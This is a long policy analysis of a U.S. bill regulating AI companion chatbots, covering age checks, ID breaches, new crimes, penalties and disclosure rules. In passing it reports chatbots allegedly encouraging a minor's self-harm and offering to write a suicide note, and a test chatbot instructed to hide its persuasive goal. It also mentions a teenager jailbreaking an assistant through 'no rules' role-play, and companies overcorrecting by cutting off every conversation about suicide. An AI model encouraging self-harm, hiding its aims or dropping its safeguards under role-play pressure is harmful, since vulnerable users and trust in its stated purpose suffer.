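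Behavioral prediction might work better as a supplement to checking an ID or a face. After the initial check, a company could watch for signs that a child had taken over the account. This would make the periodic checks useful without requiring most adults to upload anything again. It would also require the company to keep analyzing what people tell their AI companions.

### A hypothetical companion app with 1,000 users

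Suppose a companion app has 1,000 users, of whom 200 are minors and 800 are adults spread evenly between the ages of 18 and 71. All the minors are 17, to make the test hard. The company uses Regula's algorithm, which makes errors at the rates NIST measured, and offers no other way to check age. The last column instead assumes that all 800 adults are 20.

| Challenge age | Minors admitted, of 200 | Adults refused, of 800 aged 18–71 | Adults refused if all 800 are 20 |
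|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 101 | 704 |
| 28 | 1 | 152 | 775 |

With adults of all ages, raising the cutoff from 25 to 28 keeps out about four more minors but refuses 51 more adults, roughly 13 for each minor. Many people would accept that if the adults lost only a few minutes, but fewer would if they lost a companion they had talked to every day for a year.

Adding a second method lets in more adults, but also more minors. Suppose that nine in ten of the 101 adults refused at the lower cutoff can then prove their age with an ID, leaving about 10 locked out. The 195 minors who failed the face check can try the ID check too. If one in twenty succeeds, perhaps with a borrowed ID and a weak selfie match, about 10 more minors get in. That is twice as many as the face check let through, so a company that spent heavily on its face software and little on its ID check would be neglecting the check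 that lets in more minors.

Choosing poor software would let in more minors than choosing the lower cutoff. At a challenge age of 25, the worst algorithm in NIST's test would admit 104 of the 200 minors. A system that missed 12 percent of minors, the rate reported for OpenAI's system, would admit 24.

The ages of an app's customers also affect how certain the company can be that the people it admits are adults. At the lower cutoff, when the adults trying to get in are of all ages, fewer than 1 percent of the people Regula's algorithm admits are minors. If the adults are all 20, the same algorithm at the same cutoff refuses most of them, and minors make up about 5 percent of the people it admits. Companion apps may be closer to the second case, since HereHaven's founder described its core users as roughly 16 to 25. The same face check might provide reasonable certainty on an app for retirees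 but not on one popular with college students.

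## Privacy, data security and adults without identity documents

Critics make three separate objections to the bill's age checks, often without distinguishing them. Thieves could steal the identity data that companies collect, adults would lose the chance to use an AI companion anonymously, and adults who can't prove their age would lose access entirely. Fixing one of these problems doesn't fix the others. If a company deleted every license scan within a minute, thieves would find little to steal, but the deletion wouldn't help adults who have no license to scan.

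### The data-security rules

Under the text the U.S. Senate printed in May, a company that offers an AI companion would have to:

- collect only the personal data "minimally necessary" to verify that a user is an adult or to comply with the law;
- protect that data against unauthorized access;
- use industry-standard encryption whenever it transmits the data;
- keep the data no longer than "reasonably necessary" for the same two purposes;
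- never share, transfer or sell the data to "any other entity."

The bill as introduced imposed these duties only on chatbot companies. The committee extended them to the outside firms that run age checks, which often hold the documents. It also added the ban on hiring firms tied to North Korea, China, Russia or Iran, the "covered nations" in the U.S. Code (2022). The ban might keep a hostile government from running the checks, but it doesn't stop hackers from breaking into an American firm.

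The bill states the duty to prevent unauthorized access twice. One clause requires "reasonable data security," and the next requires companies to protect the data, without limiting the duty to reasonable measures. Read literally, the second clause would make a company liable for any successful break-in, however good its defenses. A court might reject that reading because it would make the word "reasonable" in the first clause pointless. The encryption rule covers data in transit but not in storage. Reasonable security might well include encrypting stored files, but the bill doesn't specify this.

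### Using vendors and keeping proof

The bill lets a company hire an outside firm to check ages, but forbids both from transferring age-verification data to any other entity. Taken literally, this means a companion app would break the law if it collected a user's license and forwarded it to Persona, the firm that verifies ages for ChatGPT. Persona might also break the law by sending back the result, because the bill doesn't define age-verification data. Congress is unlikely to permit outside firms and then outlaw their work, so a court would probably treat the firm as part of the company's own process. That argument is weaker if the firm passes difficult cases to its own contractor.

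A company could avoid most of the problem by having users send their documents straight to the vendor, which would return only a yes or no. The sponsors could also add an exception for transfers needed to complete a check.

The limit on retention has a similar weakness, because a company may keep data for as long as it reasonably needs to "maintain compliance with this Act." If the Attorney General accused a company of admitting a 15-year-old who used a borrowed license, a stored scan of that license would be the company's best evidence that it ran a proper check. The federal government generally has five years to sue for a civil penalty, so a cautious lawyer might advise keeping every scan for that long.

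A privacy advocate would reply that the company needs to keep only a short log of each check's date, method and result. That seems the better reading of "reasonably necessary," but a log can't show that the company did the check well. Because each violation could bring a penalty of up to $250,000, some companies would want to keep the scan.

### Two breaches

NetChoice, a technology trade group, warned in *Senate Judiciary Should Oppose Digital ID Mandate for Chatbots* that the bill would create "honeypots," stores of data valuable enough to attract criminals. Other age checks have already created such stores.

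In October 2025 the messaging platform Discord announced that someone had broken into an outside customer-service provider. Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) reported that about 70,000 users may have had their government-ID photos exposed. The provider had used the photos to review appeals from people who disputed a decision about their age. According to the privacy-software company Proton, the hackers claimed to have more than 2.1 million ID photos, while the provider, 5CA, denied handling IDs for Discord or being hacked.

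The bill would not have applied to Discord's age checks, because they were not for an AI companion. If a companion company had been in the same position, the bill's rules would probably have reduced the damage without preventing the break-in. Encryption in transit does not protect stored photos. The retention limit should have led the vendor to delete photos from closed appeals, leaving only the pending ones to steal. Discord did not specify in its update how many of the 70,000 appeals were still open, so it is hard to estimate how much the limit would have helped.

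A much larger breach came to light on September 1, 2026, when the security journalist Brian Krebs reported that a criminal marketplace was selling scans of more than 153 million American and Canadian driver's licenses (Krebs on Security, 2026). Krebs traced them to IDScan, a Louisiana company that checks IDs for car-rental firms, marijuana dispensaries and other businesses. IDScan later estimated that the breach affected 13 to 15 million people but did not explain how it reached that number (Whittaker, 2026). Repeat scans of the same customers may account for some of the difference.

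By default, IDScan kept every record, and customers on its cheapest plan could not change that setting, as Krebs (2026), in *Lawmakers Probe Data Security at ID Verification Firms*, pointed out. The bill's retention rule would make that default hard to defend. The dates on two stolen scans suggest how much prompt deletion would help:

- Krebs's own scan dated from June 2025, about ten months before the intrusion began by IDScan's account. If IDScan had deleted it promptly, the hackers could not have taken it.
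- The scan of Zach Edwards, a privacy researcher, dated from August 2026, when the hackers were already inside and copying new images as they arrived. Deletion might have come too late for him.

The sellers said they had been copying data for over a year. If that is true, deletion might not have saved Krebs's scan either.

NetChoice (2026) argued in a letter before the markup that repeated age checks undermine limits on data retention, because each check gives hackers another chance to steal data. In its statement on the day of the vote, it overstated how often this would happen, claiming that users would have to verify "each time the service is used." Both versions of the bill use the word "periodically." Less frequent checks would still carry some of this risk. Suppose a company checks each user once a year, spreads the checks evenly and deletes every scan the same day. Hackers with access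 to its systems for five months, as they had at IDScan, could copy the documents of about 42 percent of its users.

On November 23, Katie Britt and Marsha Blackburn, two of the bill's sponsors, joined four other lawmakers in a letter urging IDScan, Persona and three other verification firms to limit what they collect, keep and share, Krebs reported. The letter is a sensible response to the risk of leaks, but the bill could go further. Krebs cites an Arizona age-check law for adult websites that flatly forbids keeping the material used to verify someone's age. A similar clause in the GUARD Act would settle whether a company may store scans as evidence.

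The sponsors said less about privacy at the markup. Hawley called the bill a "targeted, tailored effort," according to Roll Call. That is a fair reply to the charge that everyone would have to show ID to use a chatbot, but it doesn't address what happens to the IDs people do show. Alex Padilla's request to fine-tune the privacy rules is still unresolved.

### What anonymity is worth

An age check can end a user's anonymity even if no data leaks. EFF's *Concerns with the SCREEN Act, KOSA, the Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), a letter about other bills, contrasts online checks with showing ID to a bouncer, who looks at the card and hands it back. That contrast doesn't always hold, because many of the scans stolen in the IDScan breach came from physical counters. Privacy depends on whether anyone keeps a copy of the ID and who can connect it to what the person did next.

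Companies that run companion apps can usually already see a user's IP address and email address, and subscribers also provide payment details. But an adult with a free account and a throwaway email address can chat without giving the company a verified name.

This can matter a great deal to someone discussing health, sexuality or abuse. A man who has never told anyone he is gay may want to tell a chatbot before he tells his family. A pilot with symptoms of depression may worry about losing permission to fly. A woman trying to work out whether her partner is abusive may fear the partner more than a hacker, because the partner might see a notice about an age check in a shared bank account or on a shared phone. Larry Baldwin of the security firm Cybera told Krebs on Security that the stolen license scans could expose people fleeing domestic violence, who cannot easily change their faces.

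EFF expects that many people would give up AI companions rather than submit to an identity check, though nobody has a good estimate of how many. Some of them might be better off talking to a doctor or a hotline, but those who aren't ready to do that may end up talking to no one.

The bill's definition of an AI companion makes the problem worse. An adult could ask an ordinary chatbot about the symptoms of a disease without proving their age. If they also said how frightened they were, and the chatbot responded like a close friend, the exchange would begin to meet the definition. The age checks would therefore apply mainly to conversations where anonymity matters most.

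The security rules also leave out what users tell their companions, covering only the data a company collects to verify age. If the bill had been in force during Character.AI's bankruptcy, it would have barred the company from selling users' license scans but not their conversation records, which are among the assets for sale.

### Proving only that someone is over 18

An AI companion company needs to know whether a user is an adult, but not the user's name or birth date. Some digital credentials can prove that someone is an adult without revealing either. McConvey (2026) writes in *More than 170M ID scans for sale on dark web* that the IDScan breach strengthened the case for these credentials.

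The simpler kind is a token. A bank, a motor-vehicle agency or a verification firm checks someone's ID once and puts a digitally signed statement on their phone that the holder is over 18. The phone presents the statement to the companion app, which checks the signature and receives no other information about the person. But if someone uses the same token in two apps, the companies running them can tell that they share a customer. An issuer that records each token's number could also work with an app company to identify the user. Single-use tokens prevent matching across apps, and an issuer can sign tokens without seeing their numbers, which makes them much harder to trace.

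A zero-knowledge proof reveals even less. The phone holds a signed credential containing the person's birth date but sends the app only a mathematical proof. The proof shows that a recognized issuer signed the credential and that the birth date in it is at least 18 years ago. The app can verify this without seeing the date, the name or the signature, so it has nothing to match against the issuer's records.

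These methods also have weaknesses. A proof shows that an adult obtained the credential, not that an adult is holding the phone, and stronger anonymity makes it harder to notice when a dozen teenagers share one adult's credential. The software can also fail even when the mathematics is sound. NetChoice wrote that security experts hacked the European Union's new age-verification app in two minutes. Someone still has to check a document at the start, so these methods don't help people without documents.

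The bill permits both methods, most clearly through its catch-all for other commercially reasonable methods. The introduced version required existing users to provide "age data," but the committee's reported version requires only verification that the user is an adult, which suits these methods better. They also largely avoid the ban on transfers, because the user presents the proof and the issuer sends nothing to the app.

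But the bill doesn't require companies to offer them. One could argue that collecting a license is never "minimally necessary" when a token would do. A company would reply that the phrase limits what it may collect under the method it has chosen, and the bill leaves that choice to the company. The Attorney General probably could not require tokens by regulation, because the bill doesn't expressly authorize that.

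### How many adults lack identification

EFF correctly says that millions of Americans have no current government ID. The bill calls for a government-issued document that can be used to determine whether the person is an adult. It does not require the document to be current, and an expired license still shows a birth date.

The best figures on adults without identity documents come from University of Maryland research on voter-ID laws. *Who Lacks ID in America Today?* (Rothschild, Novey and Hanmer, 2024) analyzes a national survey, and the university's Center for Democracy and Civic Engagement estimates how many adult citizens have no government photo ID. *New Voter ID Laws May Stop Millions From Participating in 2024 Election*, also from the university, reports how many have no current driver's license.

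| Adults | Estimate | Could they use an ID under the bill? |
|---|---|---|
| No government photo ID of any kind | 2.6 million | Probably not, unless the company accepts other documents |
| No current driver's license | 20.76 million | Often, with a passport, a state ID or an expired license |
| No license or state ID, or none with their current name and address | 34.5 million | Usually, because the bill doesn't require a current address |

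The 2.6 million are about 1 percent of adult citizens, and some of them could prove their age through a bank or a face check. The number shut out could still be larger, because a company might refuse expired documents even though the bill doesn't require this. Most of these adults may never want an AI companion. But the university also found that young adults are among the most likely to lack current photo ID, and face checks with a high cutoff reject nearly all 18-year-olds, so the same people could easily fail both an ID check and a face check.

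### A frozen account and no appeal

A 19-year-old who has talked to the same AI companion for a year might not drive, might never have had a passport and might get his wages on a prepaid card. His mother might have set up his phone under her own account. On the day the law takes effect, the company would freeze his companion account, as the bill requires.

A 19-year-old with no ID to upload and no bank account in his own name would probably fail a face check with a cutoff of 25, as would most people his age. His phone account can't be used to confirm his age, because the verified adult on it is his mother. The bill would let the chatbot company accept another form of identification backed by authentic documents, perhaps a student card and a birth certificate, but the company doesn't have to offer that option. He could apply for a state ID card, but that might take weeks and would also require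 documents.

The bill doesn't provide an appeal for an adult who is wrongly refused. It doesn't require the company to explain the refusal, offer another way to verify age, decide within a set time or save the person's conversations while the account is frozen. The company would be free to check the person's age again, and it would have a commercial reason to keep an adult customer. But it could face a large penalty for breaking the age-check rules, and the bill has no penalty for wrongly refusing an adult.

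An appeal would be a new requirement, so the Attorney General probably couldn't add one by regulation. Congress could write one into the bill, set a deadline, and require companies to offer at least one way to prove age without a photo ID. Congress should also require companies to delete the documents as soon as they decide the appeal, since the ID photos in the Discord breach came from people appealing decisions about their age.

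## The new crimes and the civil penalties

Section 4 of the bill would create federal crimes for offering a chatbot that engages minors sexually or pushes them toward suicide, self-injury or violence. Section 7 would let the government sue companies that break the companion ban or the rules on age checks and disclosures. Both sections set a basic maximum penalty of $250,000. The crimes cover every AI chatbot, including general assistants such as ChatGPT, but a prosecutor has to prove what the company knew or recklessly ignored. The civil penalties don't require that proof and are probably the larger financial risk for most companies.

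### What a prosecutor would have to prove

Both crimes involve making an AI chatbot publicly available. Under the text the U.S. Senate printed in May, a company is guilty if it does this "knowing or with reckless disregard for the fact that" the chatbot behaves in one of the forbidden ways. The company can be guilty even if nobody there wrote the harmful message or wanted the chatbot to produce it.

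The bill doesn't define reckless disregard. In criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk, so a company that never suspected a problem would not be guilty, even if it had been careless. The prosecutor would also have to show that the company knew the users involved were minors or recklessly ignored that fact.

The sexual offense applies to a chatbot that "engages minors in" sexually explicit conduct, erotically describes or simulates such conduct to them, or gives them certain erotic material. The bill borrows its definition of sexually explicit conduct from the federal law on child sexual abuse images, which lists acts such as intercourse and masturbation, whether actual or simulated. If a chatbot called a 14-year-old its sweetheart or described a kiss, that would not meet the definition. The bill doesn't define "erotically," but the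 word presumably excludes a plain answer about contraception.

The violence offense applies to a chatbot that "solicits, induces, or coerces minors" to commit suicide or homicide, injure themselves, or carry out imminent unlawful violence. Soliciting means urging, so a prosecutor could rely on a message that the child ignored. Inducing usually means successfully persuading someone, so a prosecutor trying to prove it would face the same problem of proving causation that the families face in their lawsuits.

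None of the three verbs clearly covers help, such as ChatGPT's alleged offer to write Adam Raine's suicide note. A prosecutor could argue that the offer was part of a longer inducement, since ChatGPT had also discouraged Adam from letting his family find out. OpenAI could respond that helping someone carry out a decision is different from talking them into it. California's law avoids this argument by punishing anyone who deliberately aids, advises or encourages suicide. The case of Jane Doe's son fits the federal wording better because, by her account, the chatbot introduced the idea of self-injury.

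### What the committee changed

| | Introduced text | Reported text |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be guilty | Anyone who designs, develops or makes available a chatbot | Anyone who makes a chatbot publicly available |
| Sexual offense | The chatbot "poses a risk" of getting minors to engage in, describe or simulate sexual conduct, or to create or send sexual images | The chatbot engages minors in sexual conduct, erotically describes or simulates it to them, or gives them certain erotic material |
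| Violence offense | The chatbot encourages, promotes or coerces suicide, self-injury or imminent violence, with no limit to minors | The chatbot solicits, induces or coerces minors to commit suicide, self-injury, imminent unlawful violence or homicide |
| Maximum fine | $100,000 per offense | $250,000 per offense |

The most important change was dropping the phrase "poses a risk." Any chatbot that can talk freely poses some risk of steering a minor toward something sexual, and every developer knows this. Read literally, the introduced text could have made almost all developers guilty as soon as they launched a chatbot. *The GUARD Act would sacrifice privacy and parental rights*, a critique of that version from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, objected that it punished the possibility of harm rather than harm itself. The reported text mostly answers this objection because a prosecutor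 would have to show what the chatbot actually does. The House companion bill still has the old wording and fine.

Dropping "design" and "develop" protects a contractor who builds a chatbot that another company offers to the public, although general federal law still punishes anyone who intentionally helps someone commit a crime. Limiting the violence offense to minors also removed some strange results. Under the introduced text, a chatbot that sympathetically explained Oregon's assisted-dying law to a terminally ill adult might have been "promoting" suicide. Adding "unlawful" protects a chatbot that teaches self-defense.

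The introduced text covered chatbots that pressed a minor to create or send sexual images, but the reported text doesn't mention such requests. A prosecutor could argue that the chatbot had engaged the child in sexually explicit conduct if the child complied, but if the child refused, there might be no crime under the bill unless the chatbot had also described something sexual. The omission looks more like a drafting accident than a decision, since the sponsors have shown no sign of wanting to permit such requests.

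### Four hard cases

Suppose a 15-year-old tells a general assistant to play a character with no rules and, after an hour of trying, gets it to write an explicit sex scene. The bill has no exception for users who trick a chatbot, so the company's defense would be that it lacked the required state of mind. If it had tested its safeguards and never seen this trick, it neither knew about the problem nor consciously ignored it. That defense would be much weaker if the trick had been on Reddit for six months and employees had discussed it. The company would have a better defense against the violence offense, because a chatbot that repeats what a teenager has spent an hour demanding has not obviously solicited anything.

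A harder problem arises when a company's own tests show that its chatbot will almost certainly encourage some child to self-harm eventually, even though the risk in any one conversation is tiny. If the chatbot does so once in every 100,000 test conversations with simulated teenagers who mention self-harm, and real minors have a million such conversations a year, the company should expect about ten failures a year. Even with only 100,000 conversations, the chance of at least one failure is about 63 percent.

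A prosecutor could argue that this company knows its chatbot solicits minors to injure themselves. The company would respond that the phrase doesn't describe a chatbot that responds safely 99,999 times out of 100,000. The company has a good case if it is working to fix the failures, because that is hard to describe as disregarding them. Its case is much worse if it filed the test report and did nothing.

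The bill doesn't specify an acceptable failure rate. The reported text also still lacks the safe harbor that Reason Foundation wanted, a rule protecting developers who document their tests and respond to the risks they find. A test report is evidence that a company knew about a risk, so a cautious lawyer might advise the company to test less. Courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but it is harder to prove than knowledge documented in a report. The sponsors could remove the incentive to test less by protecting companies that test regularly and promptly fix the problems they find.

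Freely downloadable models are difficult for a different reason. Some companies publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Weights can't converse until someone runs them with other software, so the publisher could argue that it has not made a chatbot available. Anyone who puts the model on a public website has clearly made one available. OpenCharacter, the small app that let users connect models without guardrails, might therefore face more legal risk than the companies that made the models.

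The publisher is also better protected when it learns of a danger only after release. A company that hosts its own chatbot makes it available every day, so anything it learns after launch can count against it from then on. A publisher can take down its own copy but can't recall the ones people have already downloaded, and a court would probably not treat it as still making those copies available.

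Finally, suppose a 16-year-old uses a writing assistant to draft a novel in which two characters have sex and one later urges the other to kill himself. The suicide scene is probably lawful because one character is urging another, not the chatbot urging the teenager. The sex scene is riskier because the bill has no exception for literature and covers sexually explicit conduct even when it isn't obscene. A bookstore could sell the same teenager a novel with that scene without violating the bill. Because the assistant isn't an AI companion, the bill wouldn't require the company to check its users' ages. But the company might check them anyway or refuse to write sex scenes for anyone, which is one reason the offense raises First Amendment questions.

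### How large a criminal fine could be

The bill sets a maximum fine "per offense" but doesn't define what counts as an offense. If a company released three versions of a chatbot with the same known fault, and the chatbot sent sexual content to 40 minors in a total of 300 conversations, it is unclear whether that would count as one offense, three, 40 or 300.

| What counts as one offense | Number of offenses | Maximum fine |
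|---|---|---|
| Offering the chatbot at all | 1 | $250,000 |
| Each version | 3 | $750,000 |
| Each minor | 40 | $10 million |
| Each conversation | 300 | $75 million |

A court would probably count offenses by chatbot or version, because the criminal act is making a chatbot publicly available, which the company does once however many people use it. Most of the wording also refers to "minors" in the plural. In *Bell v. United States* (1955), the U.S. Supreme Court counted one offense when a man violated the Mann Act by transporting two women in the same vehicle. The Act made it a crime to take "any woman or girl" across state lines for prostitution, and the Court reasoned that Congress had not clearly made each woman a separate offense. Three dissenting justices objected that this made it easier to transport women "by the bus load."

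Prosecutors' best argument for counting each child separately is that the bill bans giving erotic material to "a minor." If Congress wants a separate fine for every child, it could easily add a sentence saying so.

The maximum could also exceed $250,000 for a single offense. Under Title 18 of the U.S. Code, a court can fine a defendant up to twice what it gained from a crime or twice what other people lost, unless working out the amount would unduly complicate sentencing. A criminal law can exempt an offense by citing this rule, but the bill doesn't. If a family lost $200,000 paying for a child's residential treatment because of the offense, the maximum would be $400,000.

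A Justice Department manual warns prosecutors who use this rule to consider *Apprendi v. New Jersey*, a 2000 decision that generally requires a jury to find the facts that raise a maximum sentence. A company's gain would be especially hard to prove because most people who paid for a faulty chatbot would never have encountered the fault.

The bill sets no prison term for the new crimes, so the U.S. Code classifies them as infractions, the lowest grade of federal offense. A judge could still put a convicted company on probation for up to a year and might order it to compensate victims. Criminal fines go into the Crime Victims Fund, according to the Congressional Budget Office's estimate for another bill, *S. 3023, as passed by the Senate* (2026).

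### Whether Section 230 would block a prosecution

Section 230, which shields online services from liability for what other people post, has an exception for federal criminal law. The new crimes would be part of the federal criminal code, so Section 230 would not stop a prosecution even if it covered chatbots. The exception doesn't extend to state crimes or, as most courts read it, to private lawsuits. Section 230 could still block those cases if it protects a chatbot's own output.

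Section 230 probably doesn't protect companies from liability for what their chatbots write. Reason, a libertarian magazine, quotes the law's key sentence, which applies only to information "provided by another information content provider." When a chatbot composes a reply, there is usually no other provider. A company could argue that the chatbot only remixes what other people have written. The Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* counters with law professor Eugene Volokh's point that people also rearrange words they have encountered but are still liable when the result is defamatory.

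The remix argument is especially weak in the families' cases. Character.AI could point out that users create many of its characters, but its model generates their replies, including the one telling Jane Doe's son not to show his parents his scars. A company would have a better argument if its chatbot had copied a passage from a website.

The court rulings so far involve other uses of AI. In *Bouck v. Meta*, a court rejected Meta's Section 230 defense in March because its generative AI had allegedly contributed to the wording of ads (Goldman 2026, *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*). The court later dismissed the case because federal securities law preempted the claims. *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, a review by the law firm Crowell & Moring, contrasts *Bouck* with *Ryan v. X Corp.*, in which the same federal district court found that X kept its protection when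 it used generative AI to moderate posts. The rulings are easy to reconcile because moderating other people's posts is different from helping to write ads, as Meta's AI allegedly did. A companion chatbot's replies are much more like the ads than like moderation decisions.

Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer, does not expect courts to draw that line. He told Fortune (2025) that they would keep extending Section 230 "as far as possible" to protect platforms. Hawley had earlier proposed a bill to deny AI companies this immunity, but Ted Cruz blocked it. *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026), a summary by the law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson, described courts as increasingly reluctant to apply the protection early in a case.

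### Who could enforce the civil rules

The US attorney general could sue over violations of section 5, which covers age checks, data security and disclosures, or section 6, which bars minors from using AI companions. A court could order the company to comply, award restitution and impose a civil penalty of up to $250,000 per violation.

The bill's civil enforcement provisions don't cover its new crimes. If a homework chatbot made all the required disclosures and then urged a child to injure herself, the government could prosecute the company but could not seek a civil penalty under the bill.

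The bill is also unclear about how to count civil violations. It says only that each violation "shall be considered a separate violation," which is circular. But the duties apply to each account or each conversation, so violations could add up much faster than crimes. An app that failed to check 1,000 accounts might face up to $250 million in penalties. A shop whose chatbot omitted a required disclosure from 10,000 conversations could in theory face $2.5 billion.

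A judge would almost certainly impose far less, and the Constitution forbids excessive fines. But the bill doesn't tell judges how to choose an amount. For criminal fines, the U.S. Code requires judges to consider the defendant's resources and, if the defendant is an organization, its size and what it has done to prevent another offense. A similar list for civil penalties would make them more predictable.

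The committee also reduced the attorney general's powers. The bill as introduced let the attorney general subpoena documents and testimony during an investigation, but the version the committee reported does not. Investigators would have to rely on complaints, powers under other laws or evidence obtained after filing a lawsuit. The attorney general could still write regulations, including for the new crimes, but could not use them to impose requirements that the bill doesn't expressly authorize. The attorney general could try to explain in a regulation what counts as reckless under section 4, but courts would decide for themselves.

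State attorneys general could sue over sections 5 and 6, but only for an injunction, a court order to stop or correct a violation. EFF wrongly suggests that state officials could enforce the $250,000 fines. A state could still seek penalties under its own chatbot law, which the bill leaves in force if it is at least as protective as the bill. In states without such a law, punishing a company for admitting minors would depend mainly on the federal government.

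The bill would give families no express right to sue, and courts rarely infer one that Congress didn't write. The omission is surprising because Hawley told the September 2025 hearing that reform should start with letting victims sue. Proof that a company broke the new rules might still help a family in a state negligence case.

### Deterrence and the risk of blocking minors

The case for large penalties is that a company will fix a dangerous chatbot if ignoring the danger costs more than fixing it. Nobody has measured whether penalties like these change how companies build chatbots, so for now the case relies on reasoning about incentives.

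A single fixed penalty could drive small developers out of serving minors while doing little to deter large companies. Suppose a small tutoring app earns $5 a year from each of its 2,000 users under 18, or $10,000 in total. If serving them carries a 5 percent annual chance of one $250,000 penalty, the expected cost is $12,500 a year, so the app would do better to block them. A company that earns the same amount from each of two million minors makes $10 million a year from them, and the same risk would barely affect it.

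Counting each child or account as a separate violation would reverse much of this, because a large company's potential penalties would grow with its number of users. That is a good reason to expect the civil penalties to deter companies more than the criminal fines, which courts will probably count by chatbot or version. A conviction could still damage a large company's reputation far more than the fine would damage its finances. But prosecutors would first have to prove knowledge or recklessness beyond a reasonable doubt, and they may not spend years on an infraction.

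EFF predicts that smaller developers especially may block younger users, turn off conversational features or avoid building some tools. The bill already requires companies to block minors from AI companions, so this objection matters mainly for products that minors could still use, such as tutors and general assistants. The prediction is plausible for those products, especially when it is unclear whether they count as companions, because an honest mistake could be expensive. The Record reported a broader fear that companies would keep minors away from even basic AI tools, but the definition of a companion, as reported, makes that much less likely.

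Because blocking minors requires age checks, some developers would find it cheaper to filter out sexual content and self-harm. A filter would reduce the risk of prosecution, but it would not protect a developer from a civil penalty if a court decided the product was a companion.

Companies might also overcorrect by limiting what chatbots discuss. ITIF warns that vague duties to prevent harm could lead services to restrict helpful material about suicide, eating disorders and sexuality. It was criticizing bills with a general "duty of care," whereas the GUARD Act's ban on soliciting, inducing or coercing is much clearer. A chatbot can talk with a frightened 15-year-old about suicide without encouraging it. But automated filters make mistakes, and a cautious company might cut off every such conversation and give a hotline number instead. ITIF cites a 2025 study in which one in eight adolescents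 used chatbots for mental-health advice, so this could affect many teenagers who want help.

Congress could reduce these risks and still keep large penalties. It could let a company correct a first good-faith mistake about whether its product is a companion, and tie the maximum civil penalty to revenue. A small tutoring company would then have less reason to shut out teenagers, and a large company could not treat the penalty as a minor expense.

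## What chatbots would have to tell their users

The bill's disclosure rules are broader than its ban and age checks because they apply to every AI chatbot and protect adults as well as minors. Under the text the U.S. Senate printed in May, a company that offers a chatbot to the public would have to make sure that it:

- discloses at the start of each conversation that it is an AI system and not a human being;
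- does not claim to be human, or otherwise respond deceptively, when a user asks whether it is;
- never represents itself, directly or indirectly, as a licensed professional, such as a therapist, physician, lawyer or financial adviser;
- discloses, at the start of each conversation and at "reasonably regular intervals," that it offers no psychological, medical, legal or financial services, and that people who want such advice should go to a licensed professional.

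Companies would have to add the AI notice and the services notice to conversations, while the rules against posing as a human or a professional would only forbid false claims.

### The missing 30-minute reminder

The bill as introduced would have required chatbots to disclose that they are AI at the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes after that. The committee kept the notice at the start but deleted the 30-minute reminders. The only notice that companies would have to repeat is the one about professional services.

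This is a bigger change than it seems, because the bill doesn't define "conversation." ChatGPT users start a new chat whenever they like, but a companion app can keep one thread with the same character open for months. Its maker could argue that the thread is a single conversation, so someone who talked to the character every night for a year might see the AI notice only on the first night. A court might treat each evening as a new conversation, but the sponsors could more easily define the word in the bill.

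The Attorney General could probably define it by regulation and decide how often the services notice must appear. But a regulation could not bring back the 30-minute reminder, because the bill no longer authorizes one.

### Stories, speakers and clinics

Suppose an adult is acting out a murder mystery with a chatbot that plays a Victorian detective. The user's character suspects the detective is a ghost and asks, "Are you a living man?" The rule applies when a user asks "if the chatbot is a human being," and this user is asking about the detective, so the chatbot can probably stay in character. But a lonely user might ask the same question because they really want to know, and the software can't always distinguish the two cases. A cautious company would make the chatbot break character for a sentence, which seems worthwhile to give an honest answer.

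The rule on professionals has no exception for fiction either. A chatbot playing a surgeon in a hospital drama doesn't claim to have a medical license. A character called "Psychologist" that invites users to describe their real problems comes much closer to claiming a license, even if it never mentions one, because the bill also covers indirect claims. The rule addresses Megan Garcia's complaint about characters posing as psychotherapists.

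For a voice assistant on a speaker without a screen, the company might have to play both notices aloud. Even a terse version takes about 24 words, or roughly ten seconds. Someone who asked ten questions a day, each counting as a new conversation, would spend nearly ten hours a year listening to notices. The company could argue that a notice in the app used to set up the speaker is conspicuous enough, but a guest who had never opened the app wouldn't see it.

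The bill could require a licensed clinic's chatbot to make a false statement. If the chatbot helps doctors treat patients, the clinic may well be providing medical services through it, but the chatbot would have to deny this. The clinic might avoid the rule by offering the chatbot only to its own patients, since the duties cover only publicly available chatbots, or by qualifying for the exclusion for narrow tools. But the bill has no exception for services that a licensed provider supervises. ITIF recommends clear standards for licensed AI professional services, which would at least give lawmakers a basis for such an exception.

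Users could also reasonably wonder why a general assistant says it doesn't provide medical services and then gives them a good answer about which painkiller to avoid. The bill doesn't forbid that answer, and one can argue that explaining how two drugs interact is information, not a medical service. But the notice blurs that distinction by referring users to a professional for "such advice."

Chatbots often give half of this notice already, the advice to consult a professional. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, put mental-health questions to 41 language models and collected 35,055 answers. They wrote each case as a clinician, a relative or the patient might describe it, and used another model to classify the answers. About 85 percent of the answers recommended consulting a professional, and the share was 95 percent when the question came from a patient or relative.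 Only 11 percent included a disclaimer that the model was not a doctor or not qualified to give medical advice. Human reviewers were stricter than the classifying model, counting 74 percent of a sample of answers as recommending a professional where the model counted 85 percent.

Twenty-one models gave a disclaimer in fewer than 2 percent of their answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus gave one in 91 percent. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found that disclaimers in language models' answers to medical questions fell from 26.3 percent in 2022 to 0.97 percent in 2025. The services notice would reverse that trend, but it would also appear in unrelated conversations, such as those about recipes or football.

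### What experiments have found

The best test of the AI notice is an experiment on political persuasion. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a particular policy. One group saw no label. Another saw a card before the conversation and a banner throughout it, both identifying the content as AI-generated. A third saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to hide its persuasive goal.

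| What participants saw | Average shift toward the chatbot's position, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label also had no meaningful effect on how warmly people felt toward the chatbot. People noticed it, since almost 98 percent of those who saw only the label remembered it afterward. It probably had no effect because they learned nothing new from it. In every group, including the one without a label, 98 or 99 percent knew they had talked to an AI.

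These were short conversations about policy, so they can't show how a label affects an attachment that has grown over months. But they are a good reason to doubt that the AI notice would change much for people who already know they are talking to an AI.

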